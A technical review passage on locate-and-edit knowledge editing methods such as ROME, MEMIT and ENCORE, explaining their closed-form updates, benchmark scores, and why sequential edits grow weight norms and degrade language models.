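# Norm constraints and regularisers for editing many facts in language models

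## How facts are written into a model's weights

A large language model learns facts from its training text, and some of those facts are wrong or go out of date. Retraining the whole model to correct a single fact takes far too much computation. Knowledge editing instead makes a small, targeted change to the trained model to alter what it outputs about a chosen fact without changing the rest of its behaviour. The most studied family of methods is called locate-and-edit, or locate-then-edit. These methods pick a layer that plays a large part in recalling facts, then compute a change to one weight matrix there with linear algebra instead of ordinary training.

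Editing a model's weights works well when each edit changes one fact and starts from the unedited model. Writing thousands of facts into the same model is harder because the norms of the edited matrices grow, earlier edits stop working, and the model loses general ability. Researchers have proposed many constraints and penalties to prevent this. Nearly all of them add a term to the same few equations or bound a quantity in them.

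*Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, 2025) explains the procedure with a deliberately false fact, "The capital of Malaysia is Singapore". Researchers write this as a triple of subject (Malaysia), relation (capital) and object (Singapore). A good edit makes the model complete "The capital of Malaysia is" with "Singapore", and give the same answer when the question is worded differently, without changing its answer for the capital of Thailand.

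### The residual stream and the MLP block

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each one into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. Write hˡ for the vector at one token after layer l. Then

hˡ = hˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + mˡ

where aˡ is the output of the attention block, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and mˡ is the output of the MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron), which works on each token separately. The running sum is the residual stream. At the last layer it is simply the starting vector plus every attention output plus every MLP output, so a change to one MLP block reaches everything downstream as an added vector. An oversized vector in that sum can swamp the others, which becomes a central problem once edits accumulate.

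The MLP block has two matrices with a nonlinear function σ between them:

m = W σ(W_in γ(h))

Here γ is a normalisation. The first matrix, W_in, usually expands the vector to four times its length, from 1,600 numbers to 6,400 in GPT-2 XL. The second matrix, W, brings it back to the original length. Locate-and-edit methods change W, which in Llama-type models is the down-projection matrix. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) still describes this matrix in the terms the first papers used.

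Those terms treat W as a store of keys and values. The vector k that enters W is a key, and the vector v = Wk that comes out is a value. (These are unrelated to the "keys" and "values" in attention blocks.) *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) took the idea from older work on linear associative memory. In that work, a matrix W can hold many key–value pairs at once if it minimises the squared error in WK ≈ V, where the columns of K are the keys and the columns of V are the values. In the running example, the first half of the block produces a key at the token "Malaysia" that encodes the subject. W returns a value that carries properties of Malaysia, presumably including its capital. Attention in later layers copies this information to the end of the sentence, where the model predicts the next word.

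The evidence for this picture came from causal tracing. Meng, Bau and colleagues ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual statements, first normally and then with noise added to the subject's tokens. In a third run they kept the noise but restored one internal vector to its clean state, and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. The noise lowered that probability by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring the state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of them. At that token, the peak effect was 6.6 points for MLP outputs and only 1.6 for attention outputs, which is why they chose a middle-layer MLP block and the last token of the subject.

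That is decent evidence that these layers take part in recall, but weaker evidence about where to edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reported surprising differences between causal localisation and editing, and some researchers now try every layer and keep the best. Verma and colleagues rightly caution that the layer these methods edit need not be where the model stores the fact. The key–value picture is probably best read as describing what the methods do.

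### Finding the target value

The Malaysia edit requires a key k and a target value v. To compute the key, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing, the method of Meng, Bau and colleagues) generates 50 random token sequences, each 2 to 10 tokens long, and puts "Malaysia" after each. It then records the vector that enters W at the subject's last token in each case and averages the results. The averaging is meant to make the key work in different contexts. The key doesn't depend on the relation, "capital of", so v has to supply everything specific to capitals.

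Gradient descent finds v. Unusually, it adjusts a vector and leaves every weight alone. The method replaces the MLP block's output at "Malaysia" with a free vector z, then tunes z to make "Singapore" likely after "The capital of Malaysia is". ROME's loss has two parts:

L(z) = average over prefixes of −log P(Singapore | prefix + prompt) + D_KL

The second part of the loss, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's predictions for "Malaysia is a" have moved from those of the unedited model. It discourages a z that makes the model treat Malaysia as a city. The z with the lowest loss becomes the target value v. How far to optimise z is a separate choice, and one of the remedies in later work is to stop the gradient descent early.

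### Changing the matrix

At this point W returns the old value for k, and it should return v. Infinitely many matrices would map k to v. The least-squares solution is the one that changes the outputs for other keys the least.

Nobody has a list of the keys that matter to a pretrained model, but the calculation needs only a summary of them. Let C be the average of kkᵀ over a large sample of keys, which the ROME and MEMIT papers collect by running the model on Wikipedia text. For an update Δ, the average squared change in output on those keys is the trace of ΔCΔᵀ, so C holds everything that the least-squares problem requires. ROME then solves

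minimise the average of ‖Δk₀‖² over preserved keys k₀, subject to (W + Δ)k = v

and the solution is

Δ = (v − Wk) kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The first factor is the residual, the gap between the target and what W returns now. The rest is a row vector whose product with an incoming key measures how much that key resembles k, scaled so that k gives 1. The output for the Malaysia key therefore changes by the full residual. The output for a Thailand key changes by the residual times some smaller number, and C⁻¹ keeps that number low along directions that ordinary text uses heavily. The method gets its name because a column times a row has rank one.

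Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *A Unified Framework for Model Editing*, extended the exact constraint to many facts at once. Their method, EMMET, puts the keys of all new facts into the columns of K and the targets into V, requires (W + Δ)kᵢ = vᵢ for every fact, and arrives at

Δ = (V − WK)(KᵀC⁻¹K)⁻¹KᵀC⁻¹

With a single fact, this reduces to ROME. The matrix KᵀC⁻¹K has one row and one column per fact, and its inverse becomes unstable when the keys are nearly linearly dependent. Gupta, Sajnani and Anumanchipalli found that this happens often, so they add 0.1 to the diagonal to stabilise the calculation, which means the constraint holds only approximately.

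MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer) drops exactness altogether. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, treat old and new facts as parts of one least-squares problem:

minimise λ · average of ‖Δk₀‖² + Σᵢ ‖(W + Δ)kᵢ − vᵢ‖²

The first part is the preservation term, which penalises changed outputs on keys unrelated to the edit. The second penalises misses on the new facts. Setting the derivative to zero gives Δ(λC + KKᵀ) = (V − WK)Kᵀ, and so

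Δ = (V − WK)Kᵀ(λC + KKᵀ)⁻¹

This is the baseline equation for nearly everything that came later.

The number λ sets the balance between old facts and new ones, and was 15,000 for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Because C is an average, λC is what 15,000 typical keys would add up to. A batch of 10,000 new facts therefore has roughly as much weight as the old ones, while a batch of 100 has far less. When Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues varied λ, higher values protected unrelated facts and fluency but made the edits less successful, and the best compromise was near 10,000.

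How soft is the soft version? For one fact, the closed form reduces to ROME's formula with λ added to the denominator:

Δ = (v − Wk) kᵀC⁻¹ / (λ + kᵀC⁻¹k)

The Malaysia key now receives only a fraction of the residual, kᵀC⁻¹k / (λ + kᵀC⁻¹k), and λ = 0 gives ROME back.

MEMIT has a term to protect old facts, the λC in the inverse, but some later descriptions miss it. For example, Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, write that MEMIT minimises only the error on the new facts and has no term to protect old ones. MEMIT does lack a term for facts that an earlier edit put in, since C comes from the unedited model.

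The choice between an exact and a soft constraint has made little difference in practice. Gupta and colleagues restricted ROME and MEMIT to a single layer and made 1,000 separate edits. On GPT-J, both had the same combined score for edit success and side effects, 92.34 out of 100. On Llama-2-7B, ROME led by less than a point. EMMET and MEMIT also performed similarly in batches of up to 10,000 facts. Gupta and colleagues had hoped that exact edits would do less damage elsewhere, but the two methods degraded Llama-2-7B alike on four tasks from GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. Their explanation is that the key is an average over random contexts, so hitting the target exactly at that one point helps little. This seems plausible, but they did not test it directly.

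### Spreading the change over layers

MEMIT also spreads each edit over several matrices, because earlier research had found that smaller weight changes make edits more robust. In GPT-J, causal tracing pointed to layers 3 to 8. MEMIT therefore sets its target at layer 8, as a vector z in the residual stream that makes the model answer "Singapore", and works upwards from layer 3. At each layer l, it takes the remaining gap between z and the current state at the top layer L, divides it by L − l + 1, the number of layers left to edit including l, and uses the result as the residual in the closed form. Layer 3 gets a sixth of the gap, layer 4 gets a fifth of what is left, and so on, so the shares are about equal. MEMIT recomputes the activations after each layer, since a change lower down alters the keys above it. This also lets later layers make up some of the change that the soft constraint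 left undone at earlier layers.

Spreading an update over several layers is separate from the choice of objective, which is easy to miss when papers compare ROME with MEMIT. Either method can edit one layer or several. Gupta and colleagues found that single-layer MEMIT worked for batches of up to 4,096 facts on GPT-J, 1,024 on GPT-2 XL and only 256 on Llama-2-7B. Beyond those sizes, editing more layers helped on the two GPT models but not on Llama-2-7B.

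### The datasets and the scores

Two datasets dominate the field, and they fail in different ways, so their numbers need separate reading.

CounterFact, which Meng, Bau and colleagues built for the ROME paper, has 21,919 records. Each pairs a true fact with a false replacement that the model starts out finding unlikely. One record turns the linebacker Percy Snow into a goaltender. It comes with rephrased prompts about Snow and with "neighbourhood" prompts about other linebackers, whose position should stay as it was. Three scores follow from comparing two probabilities, that of the new object and that of the true one:

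- Edit success (papers also say efficacy) is the share of edit prompts on which the new object is more probable than the true one.
- The paraphrase score (generalisation) is the same share on reworded prompts.
- The neighbourhood score (specificity or locality) is the share of neighbourhood prompts on which the true object is still the more probable.

Papers often combine the three into one score, their harmonic mean. Many also report generation entropy, which measures how varied the word sequences in the model's text are and drops when the text becomes repetitive.

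zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction) is an older question-answering dataset. The usual slice has 10,000 records, each with a real fact, a paraphrase and one unrelated fact. Its scores go by the same names but follow a stricter rule: the right answer has to be the model's top prediction, out of a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens.

The difference matters most when a model breaks. CounterFact compares only two candidates, so a model that outputs noise still scores about 50%. This can even look like progress, because unedited GPT-J has an edit success of only 15.2%, although its neighbourhood score would fall from 83.5%. On zsRE the same broken model scores close to zero. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, used MEMIT to write facts into Llama-3-8B one by one. The three scores were 50.95, 50.95 and 49.05 at the end of the CounterFact stream, and 0.95,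 0.22 and 0.22 at the end of the zsRE stream.

On CounterFact, edit success and the neighbourhood score add up to exactly 100, as they also do in the same experiment on Qwen2.5-7B (51.27 and 48.73). The two scores count opposite outcomes of the same comparison, so they would add up to 100 if the model ranked each pair of names the same way whatever the prompt. The subject of the question apparently no longer affects the ranking.

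Chance-level scores are not always caused by the editing, however. Suresh and Hariharan applied AlphaEdit, a later method that protects stored facts, to the small model Phi-3 and got 48.85% edit success on CounterFact and 0.00% on zsRE. But Phi-3 already scored 46.35% on CounterFact before any edit, which suggests a mismatch between the model and the test code.

The standard scores also miss some kinds of damage. Meng, Bau and colleagues warned that zsRE's unrelated facts detect damage poorly, because they come from a huge pool and side effects appear first on similar subjects. Neither dataset's standard scores test other facts about the *same* subject, where a key made from the subject alone should cause errors. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization*, tested such facts on three models edited with MEMIT. On questions about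 a different relation of the edited subject, the models ranked the newly written object above the correct answer in 70% to 75% of cases. For Malaysia, that would mean answering "Singapore" to a question about its official language. On questions about a different subject and the same relation, the rate was around 20%.

An edited model can also score well on probability-based measures and still generate incoherent text. In the MEMIT paper's tests on GPT-J, plain fine-tuning reached 99.4% edit success on 10,000 facts, but generation entropy fell from 622 to 294 and the model could no longer produce normal text. Suresh and Hariharan reproduced AlphaEdit's published edit scores on three models and still got incoherent text after editing, although they could not rule out a fault in the code.

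### One batch, many batches, or one fact at a time

MEMIT became known for writing many facts in a single batch. In October 2022, Meng and colleagues used it to write 10,000 CounterFact facts into GPT-J in one update. They reported 98.9% edit success, a paraphrase score of 88.6% and a neighbourhood score of 73.7%, with generation entropy almost unchanged. On GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, the three scores were 97.2%, 82.2% and 70.8%. On zsRE, MEMIT raised GPT-J's score on the edit prompts from 26.4% to 96.7%, while its score on unrelated facts stayed near 27%. ROME, which can write only one fact per update, scored 50.2%, 50.4% and 50.2% on CounterFact after the same 10,000 facts. The comparison looked like a win for MEMIT at the time, but in hindsight ROME's result was also a sign of the problems with editing in sequence.

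Many facts can be edited under three regimes, which papers' terms don't always distinguish. In single-batch editing, all the facts go into one update. In batched sequential editing, they go in group by group, often 100 at a time, and each update starts from the matrix produced by the previous one. In one-at-a-time editing, every fact gets its own update. *Is Bigger Edit Batch Size Always Better?* (2024) uses "batched edits" to mean many facts in a single update, regardless of how many updates follow. "10,000 edits" can refer to any of the three regimes, and MEMIT's results differ enormously between them.

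| How MEMIT wrote the facts | Model | CounterFact: edit success / paraphrase / neighbourhood | zsRE: same order | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 in one batch | GPT-J | 98.9 / 88.6 / 73.7 | 96.7 / 89.7 / 26.6 | Meng and colleagues |
| 10,000 in batches of 100 | GPT-2 XL | 94.0 / 79.9 / 57.9 | 74.6 / 61.8 / 22.4 | Gupta and colleagues |
| 10,000 in batches of 100 | Llama-2-7B | 81.0 / 64.7 / 61.0 | 79.5 / 74.3 / 41.8 | Gupta and colleagues |
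| 10,000 in batches of 100 | Llama-3-8B | 49.7 / 49.3 / 51.3 | 96.5 / 90.3 / 48.9 | Gupta and colleagues |
| One at a time (20,877 CounterFact, 19,086 zsRE) | GPT-J | 49.5 / 49.5 / 50.5 | 2.0 / 0.1 / 0.1 | Liu and colleagues |

The two GPT-J rows make the closest comparison, but still a rough one. The one-at-a-time streams are about twice as long. Liu and colleagues also report setting C to the identity matrix for their analysis and sequential experiments. If that covers the MEMIT baseline too, it ran with a cruder preservation term than the original. The direction of the result is still hardly in doubt. Liu and colleagues found that MEMIT collapsed on Llama-3-8B after only about 400 single edits, and *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), which used MEMIT one fact at a time on GPT-J, found a steady fall in the neighbourhood score within 2,000 edits.

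The Llama-3-8B row stands out because the same method with the same batch size scores at chance on CounterFact and above 96% on zsRE. CounterFact is harder because every edit contradicts something the model already predicts, while zsRE facts are true and the model gets some of them right before editing. That may fully explain the gap, but Gupta and colleagues do not isolate the cause. A result on zsRE alone is therefore weak evidence that a method keeps working over many edits.

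Much of the gap between batch and sequential editing follows from the closed form. In a single batch, one calculation balances all 10,000 facts against each other and against C, and measures every change from the original W. In a sequence, W is the matrix produced by the previous update. The preservation term penalises only changes from that matrix, so small disturbances to old facts add up without any penalty on the total. Earlier edits enter neither K nor C, so a later update can overwrite them with little penalty. Gradient descent also computes each new target value on a model that earlier edits have changed.

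## What happens to the weights as edits accumulate

Sequential edits damage a model slowly at first and then suddenly. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (January 2024), Akshat Gupta, Anurag Rao and Gopala Anumanchipalli used ROME to write random sets of 1,000 CounterFact facts into GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, one fact per update. As they edited, they tested the model on the facts already written and on four GLUE tasks. At first nearly every new edit succeeded, but the neighbourhood score, the GLUE scores and the share of earlier edits that the model still recalled all drifted downwards, which they called gradual forgetting. After one particular edit, the model forgot most of the earlier ones and failed the GLUE tasks, and new edits began to fail. They called this catastrophic forgetting, and it happened after about 100 edits in some sets and nearly 1,000 in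 others.

With MEMIT, the sudden phase began later, after about 1,400 single edits on GPT-J, and the model forgot only about a third as many earlier facts as it did under ROME. The pattern also appears when facts are written in batches. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, used MEMIT to write 2,000 facts into Llama-3-8B in 20 batches of 100. Edit success and GLUE scores held steady in the early batches, fell quickly after the tenth, and had almost completely collapsed by the twentieth.

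The 2024 experiments also tracked how far the edited matrix had moved from its original weights. The distance rose steadily, then spiked at the edit that broke the model. The proposed explanation was that a transformer's layers are trained to work together, so a layer that moves too far produces output the other layers can't use. This is plausible, but it doesn't specify what goes wrong with the output. In the same experiments, fine-tuning the same layer with a cap on the size of the weight change never triggered the sudden phase, but the model forgot earlier edits much faster than under ROME. A cap on size evidently doesn't protect earlier edits by itself.

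### A fault in ROME's code

Accumulation can't explain all of this early evidence, because some facts broke the model under ROME even when they were the first edit. These edits moved the matrix about 400 times as far as a normal edit did.

Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, traced the problem to the released code. ROME's formula uses one key k, averaged over random prefixes. The code mixed it with a second key k°, which comes from the prompt without any prefix:

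Δ = (v − Wk°) kᵀC⁻¹ / (kᵀC⁻¹k°)

The denominator kᵀC⁻¹k is always positive when the same key is on both sides, but with two different keys it can come close to zero, which makes the update enormous. The corrected version, r-ROME, uses the averaged key everywhere. After 5,000 single edits on GPT-J, it had an edit success of 97.9%, compared with 62.4% for the original code, and a paraphrase score of 96.2%, compared with 59.1%.

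*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) reached a similar diagnosis. On the facts that had broken the model, using only prefixed keys kept it stable, but the edits failed on plain prompts because the prefixed and unprefixed keys were so far apart. Adding one of the prefixes used in editing to the start of the test prompt raised edit success to 100%, though generalisation to rewordings stayed at 17% on GPT-2 XL and 33% on GPT-J.

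The sudden collapses in early ROME experiments therefore provide little evidence about norm growth over many edits. The gradual decline is more informative, because under r-ROME the updates still grew and general ability still fell over many edits. Gupta and colleagues regard this as an inherent limitation of ROME. MEMIT's collapses also seem to result from accumulated edits, since a fact that broke the model late in a stream of edits did no such harm when it was inserted first.

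### The edited matrix grows

The leading explanation for the remaining damage is an argument in four steps:

1. Repeated edits increase the norm of the edited matrix, while the rest of the model stays as it was.
2. The larger matrix produces longer output vectors, which make up a larger share of the residual stream.
3. The edited layers then dominate the model's final representation, and information from other layers is drowned out.
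4. Tasks that need this information fail, so general ability falls.

Two 2025 papers from Akshat Gupta's group at Berkeley supply most of the evidence, so the argument rests heavily on one group's measurements.

In *Norm Growth and Stability Challenges in Localized Sequential Knowledge Editing*, Gupta, Fang and colleagues (2025) made 2,000 sequential edits to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with each of four methods. These were ROME, MEMIT, PMET (which edits the same layers as MEMIT) and MEND (which trains a second network to produce the weight changes and edits layers near the top of the model). The Frobenius norm of the edited matrices rose under all four. MEND doesn't use the least-squares formulas, so the growth can't be specific to them. Performance also fell on a set of eight tasks that included MMLU, although each task had only 100 questions, too few to detect a small decline on any one of them.

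This growth isn't a mathematical necessity. For any update,

‖W + Δ‖² = ‖W‖² + ‖Δ‖² + 2⟨W, Δ⟩

where ⟨W, Δ⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. An update that points against W can shrink it. But if the update has nothing to do with W, the last term is close to zero and the norm goes up. Some growth is therefore the default. Unrelated updates of constant size δ would take the norm to √(‖W₀‖² + nδ²) after n edits, which is fairly slow growth. Under MEMIT the norm can rise much faster, nearly exponentially in the experiments of Liu and colleagues in *Norm Anchors*, who attribute this to a feedback loop between the matrix and the target values.

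The size of the effect varies widely. Gupta and colleagues measured it on Llama-3-8B in the paper that introduced ENCORE, which combines a norm penalty with early stopping of the target-value search. *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared editing with fine-tuning on GPT-2 XL.

| What changed the weights | Where | Change in norm | Source |
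|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, 10,000 edits | GPT-J, layer 3 | 105.5 to 20,947 | Zhang and colleagues |
| MEMIT, 10,000 edits | Llama-3-8B, layers 4–8 | to more than 10 times the original | Gupta and colleagues (ENCORE) |
| AlphaEdit, 10,000 edits | Llama-3-8B, layers 4–8 | to about twice the original | Gupta and colleagues (ENCORE) |
| ROME, sequential edits | GPT-2 XL, edited layer | up 317% (L1 norm) | Xu and colleagues |
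| MEMIT, sequential edits | GPT-2 XL, edited layer | up 61% (L1 norm) | Xu and colleagues |
| Fine-tuning | GPT-2 XL, selected layers | at most 0.27% (L1 norm) | Xu and colleagues |

The L1 figures aren't comparable with the others. In the GPT-J experiment, the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values of the entries) rose less than sixfold, from 688,000 to 3.92 million, while the Frobenius norm rose almost 200-fold. The Frobenius norm squares the entries, which gives large ones extra weight, so a gap this wide means that a very small fraction of the entries accounts for most of the growth.

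Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, derived a worst-case bound on the norm's growth, assuming that keys and residuals have bounded length. For one fact with residual r, the norm of MEMIT's update can't exceed ‖r‖ / (2√μ), where μ is the smallest eigenvalue of λC. Nothing in MEMIT's formula makes later updates smaller, so the bound on the total grows in proportion to the number of edits, t. If the keys of all earlier edits are added to the matrix that MEMIT inverts, that matrix grows roughly in proportion to t, so the bound on the t-th update shrinks like 1/t and the bound on the total grows only like log t. When all t facts are edited in one batch, the total stays below a constant.

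These are upper bounds, and real growth can be slower. The assumption behind them also fails near collapse. Liu and colleagues point out in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* that keys and residuals can get longer as W grows, which is how the norm can still explode.

### The edited layers take over the residual stream

An increase in the Frobenius norm of Δ does not necessarily make the outputs grow, because the norm treats all input directions alike, whereas real keys use some directions much more than others. MEMIT's preservation term could in principle keep the outputs on ordinary text almost unchanged however large Δ became. Whether the outputs grow is therefore an empirical question.

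In the ENCORE paper, Gupta and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on 30,000 Wikipedia examples before and after 10,000 edits. For each example, they measured the length of every vector that an attention or MLP block adds to the residual stream, and divided it by the sum of all those lengths. Layer 8, the last edited layer, accounted for about 1% of the total in the unedited model, 7% after AlphaEdit, and almost 40% after MEMIT. The five edited layers together accounted for 85% after MEMIT.

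This is the best evidence in the argument, mainly because the test text was ordinary Wikipedia prose, the kind of text the preservation term is supposed to protect. The edited layers produced long vectors on that text as well as for the edited subjects. However, a share of summed lengths is only a rough measure of influence, since long vectors can partly cancel each other.

### Why one long vector drowns out the others

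Let **a** be the output of an edited layer and **b** the sum of everything else in the residual stream. If edits stretch **a** by a factor g, the stream becomes **s** = g**a** + **b**, and its squared length is

‖**s**‖² = g²‖**a**‖² + 2g **a**·**b** + ‖**b**‖²

The first term grows with the square of g and soon outweighs the others, so the length of **s** approaches that of g**a**. The cosine of the angle between **s** and **a** approaches 1, so the stream also ends up pointing in the direction of **a**.

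Stretching **a** leaves **b** itself unchanged, but layer normalisation then shrinks it. Each attention and MLP block, and the final step that predicts the next token, receives a normalised copy of the residual stream. Llama models divide the vector by its root-mean-square size, and GPT models subtract the mean first. Both methods keep the total size fixed, so a longer **a** makes **b** a smaller part of the result. Suppose **a** and **b** start out equally long and at right angles. Before any stretching, **b** contributes a component of 1/√2, or about 0.71, to the normalised direction. With g = 10 it contributes 1/√101, or about 0.10. Later layers therefore receive the information from **b** at about a seventh of its usual strength, while their weights are still suited to the old proportions.

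The same reasoning explains why growth need not be harmful. Growth affects the predictions only if it changes the sizes of the initial embeddings and block outputs relative to one another. If they all grew by the same factor, normalisation would cancel it and the predictions would stay the same.

In the norm-growth paper, Gupta and colleagues compare editing with ordinary training. They examined versions of Llama-2-7B after continued pretraining on 20 billion tokens of Python code, after full fine-tuning on 110,000 programming questions, and after fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains small low-rank additions to the weights. The norms of the MLP and attention matrices rose in all three cases. They consider this growth harmless because all the matrices grow together, whereas editing enlarges a few and leaves the rest unchanged.

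The mathematics supports the claim about imbalance better than the fine-tuning comparison does. On GPT-2 XL, Xu and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed the L1 norm by no more than 0.27%. If growth in fine-tuning is usually that small, it may be harmless just because it is small. A convincing comparison would need growth of similar size in two models, spread over all layers in one and confined to a few in the other.

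### Shorter streams and shifted activations

One measurement seems to contradict the second step, because longer vectors from the edited layers should lengthen the residual stream too. In the norm-growth paper, Gupta and colleagues ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through edited models and measured the length of the residual stream. In GPT-2 XL with ROME, it stayed the same up to layer 17, the edited layer, and fell in later layers. After 2,000 edits, it was only about half its original length at layer 40.

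Both findings can hold because the stream is a sum over many layers, and the later layers can contribute less after editing. Suppose the edited layer originally adds a vector of length 1 and the other layers add 19 in the same direction, for a total of 20. After editing, it adds 4 and the others add 6. The stream is half as long, but the edited layer's share has gone from 5% to 40%. Gupta and colleagues report that, in the ENCORE measurements, the outputs of edited layers do get longer while those of the layers that follow get shorter. This can happen because normalisation makes a later block respond to the stream's direction and not its length, and the block may produce a weaker output when the direction is unfamiliar.

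One detail remains odd, because a longer output at layer 17 should lengthen the stream just after that layer, unless the output points partly against what is already there. The two sets of results also come from partly different models and methods, so this reconciliation is reasonable but unproven.

There is good evidence that the direction does become unfamiliar. For each pair of layers in the unedited GPT-2 XL, Gupta and colleagues trained a linear classifier that could distinguish residual-stream vectors from the two layers with close to 100% accuracy. When they applied the same classifiers to the edited model, accuracy dropped for layers just after the edited one, and after 2,000 edits some layers' vectors lay in regions that had belonged to other layers.

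Other groups see a similar shift with different methods:

- In *Norm Anchors*, Liu and colleagues recorded activations at the edited layer on 1,000 factual prompts that weren't among the edits. Under MEMIT their average moved away from its original position and they became more scattered, much more so after 500 edits than after 100.
- Zhang and colleagues found a visible shift in Llama-3-8B after 20,000 edits with AlphaEdit, so protecting stored facts doesn't fully prevent it.
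- Xu and colleagues plotted the values that GPT-2 XL and Llama-3-8B recalled on prompts from an unrelated task. A straight line could largely separate the edited model's values from the original ones.

The shift complicates the third step. Later layers may fail because the information they need has become too weak, or because the edited layers now give them inputs unlike any that occurred in training. The second problem could arise without any layer dominating the residual stream.

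### Does the growth cause the loss of ability?

The weight norm and general ability often change at the same time. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu and colleagues wrote 10,000 facts one at a time and tracked the norm and accuracy on SST-2, a sentiment task. With a version of MEMIT that also protects earlier edits, the norm shot up at around 6,000 edits, just as accuracy fell sharply.

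Accuracy seems to fall only slightly when the weight norm grows slightly. The same paper presents a sequential form of MEMIT designed to give the same result as one large batch. On Qwen3-8B, the norm at layer 4 rose from 170 after 1,000 edits to 212 after 10,000, while SST-2 accuracy fell from 83.0% to 81.5% and MMLU from 72.5% to 70.5%. All the scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests tests of about 200 questions, so the drops in accuracy may be noise.

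This correlation is weak evidence of causation because both quantities depend on the number of edits. Near collapse, damage may also increase the matrix's norm, because a damaged model can need larger target values, which enlarge the norm further. Size alone also doesn't determine the damage. When Zhang and colleagues added random changes of identical Frobenius norm to Llama-3-8B, the damage ranged from severe to negligible depending on which singular directions of the matrix the changes affected.

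A fair test would limit the norm and keep everything else as similar as possible. The model should then retain its general ability after the same number of edits. Edit success must also stay about the same, because a limit tight enough to block the edits would protect the model too. The edited layers' share of the residual stream should also return towards its original level, because the argument depends on that share. If the benefit appears with only one editing method, something specific to that method is probably involved.

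Most interventions so far change several things at once. When Xu and colleagues set more and more columns of the update to zero, the recalled values moved back towards those of the original model, but zeroing columns also removes part of the edit. Zhang and colleagues filtered out changes to the leading singular directions, and the norm at GPT-J's layer 3 reached only 163 after 10,000 edits instead of 20,947. The result doesn't show how much of the benefit came from smaller updates and how much from safer directions.

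Another useful experiment would be to scale the edited layers' outputs in a collapsed model back to their original length. This should restore much of the lost ability if those outputs were merely so large that they outweighed the other layers' outputs, but most of the damage would remain if their content had become wrong.

The ENCORE paper comes closest to a direct test. Gupta and colleagues added a norm penalty to MEMIT to check their hypothesis. The edited models kept their general ability for much longer, and edit scores improved on the two Llama models. Adding the same penalty to EMMET did not appreciably improve general ability.

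## Penalising the size of the weight change

The norm penalty in the ENCORE paper is probably the simplest remedy for growing weight matrices. Gupta and colleagues kept MEMIT's procedure and added a penalty that increases with the size of the weight change. This penalty sets no fixed limit, although papers often call it a norm constraint. A large update is still possible if it reduces the error terms in the objective by more than it increases the penalty.

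### Adding the penalty to MEMIT

The penalty adds a third term to MEMIT's objective, the squared Frobenius norm of the update multiplied by a weight λₙ:

minimise λ · average of ‖Δk₀‖² + Σᵢ ‖(W + Δ)kᵢ − vᵢ‖² + λₙ‖Δ‖²

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to Δ is zero. After dropping a common factor of 2, that means

λΔC + (W + Δ)KKᵀ − VKᵀ + λₙΔ = 0

Collecting the terms in Δ gives Δ(λC + KKᵀ + λₙI) = (V − WK)Kᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, and so

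Δ = (V − WK)Kᵀ(λC + KKᵀ + λₙI)⁻¹

This is MEMIT's formula with λₙI added to the matrix being inverted. The matrix stays the same size, so the penalty adds almost no computation to an edit. Statisticians call this technique ridge regression.

The norm penalty can also be read as a second preservation term, with random noise in place of keys from Wikipedia. This is because the average of ‖Δx‖² over random vectors x, whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, is exactly ‖Δ‖². C protects each direction in proportion to how much ordinary text uses it, while λₙI protects all directions equally.

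### Which directions the penalty restrains

The eigenvectors of C make the difference between the two terms explicit. C is symmetric, so its eigenvectors qᵢ can all be at right angles to one another, and each eigenvalue cᵢ is the mean square of the preserved keys' components along qᵢ. Let κᵢ be the component of a new key k along qᵢ, and let r be the residual v − Wk. For a single fact, the penalised update then satisfies

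Δqᵢ = r κᵢ / [(λcᵢ + λₙ)(1 + E)], where E = Σⱼ κⱼ² / (λcⱼ + λₙ)

and the output for k moves by a fraction E / (1 + E) of the residual.

Without a penalty, the divisor is λcᵢ(1 + E). Along directions in which preserved keys have almost no component, cᵢ is close to zero and MEMIT can change the matrix almost freely. The penalty adds λₙ to λcᵢ, so the sum never falls below λₙ. This has little effect on the update where λcᵢ is much larger than λₙ, but shrinks it sharply where λcᵢ is much smaller.

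Real keys are distributed unevenly enough for this to matter. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Editing Large Language Models with Geometry-Aware Regularization* that 1,472 of the 14,336 directions in the last edited layer of Llama-3-8B account for half of the keys' variance.

A deliberately extreme two-dimensional example shows the effect. Suppose that λC is a diagonal matrix with entries 100 and 0.001, so that preserved keys are typically about 300 times larger in the first direction than in the second. The new key is k = (1, 0.1). Relative to its first component, its second is about 30 times larger than is typical of the preserved keys. W maps this key to a single number, which is 1 too low.

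Without a penalty, E = 1/100 + 0.01/0.001 = 10.01. The update is Δ ≈ (0.001, 9.08), and the output rises by 10.01/11.01, or 91% of the missing value. Nearly all of the rise comes from the second direction, because changes there hardly affect the preserved keys.

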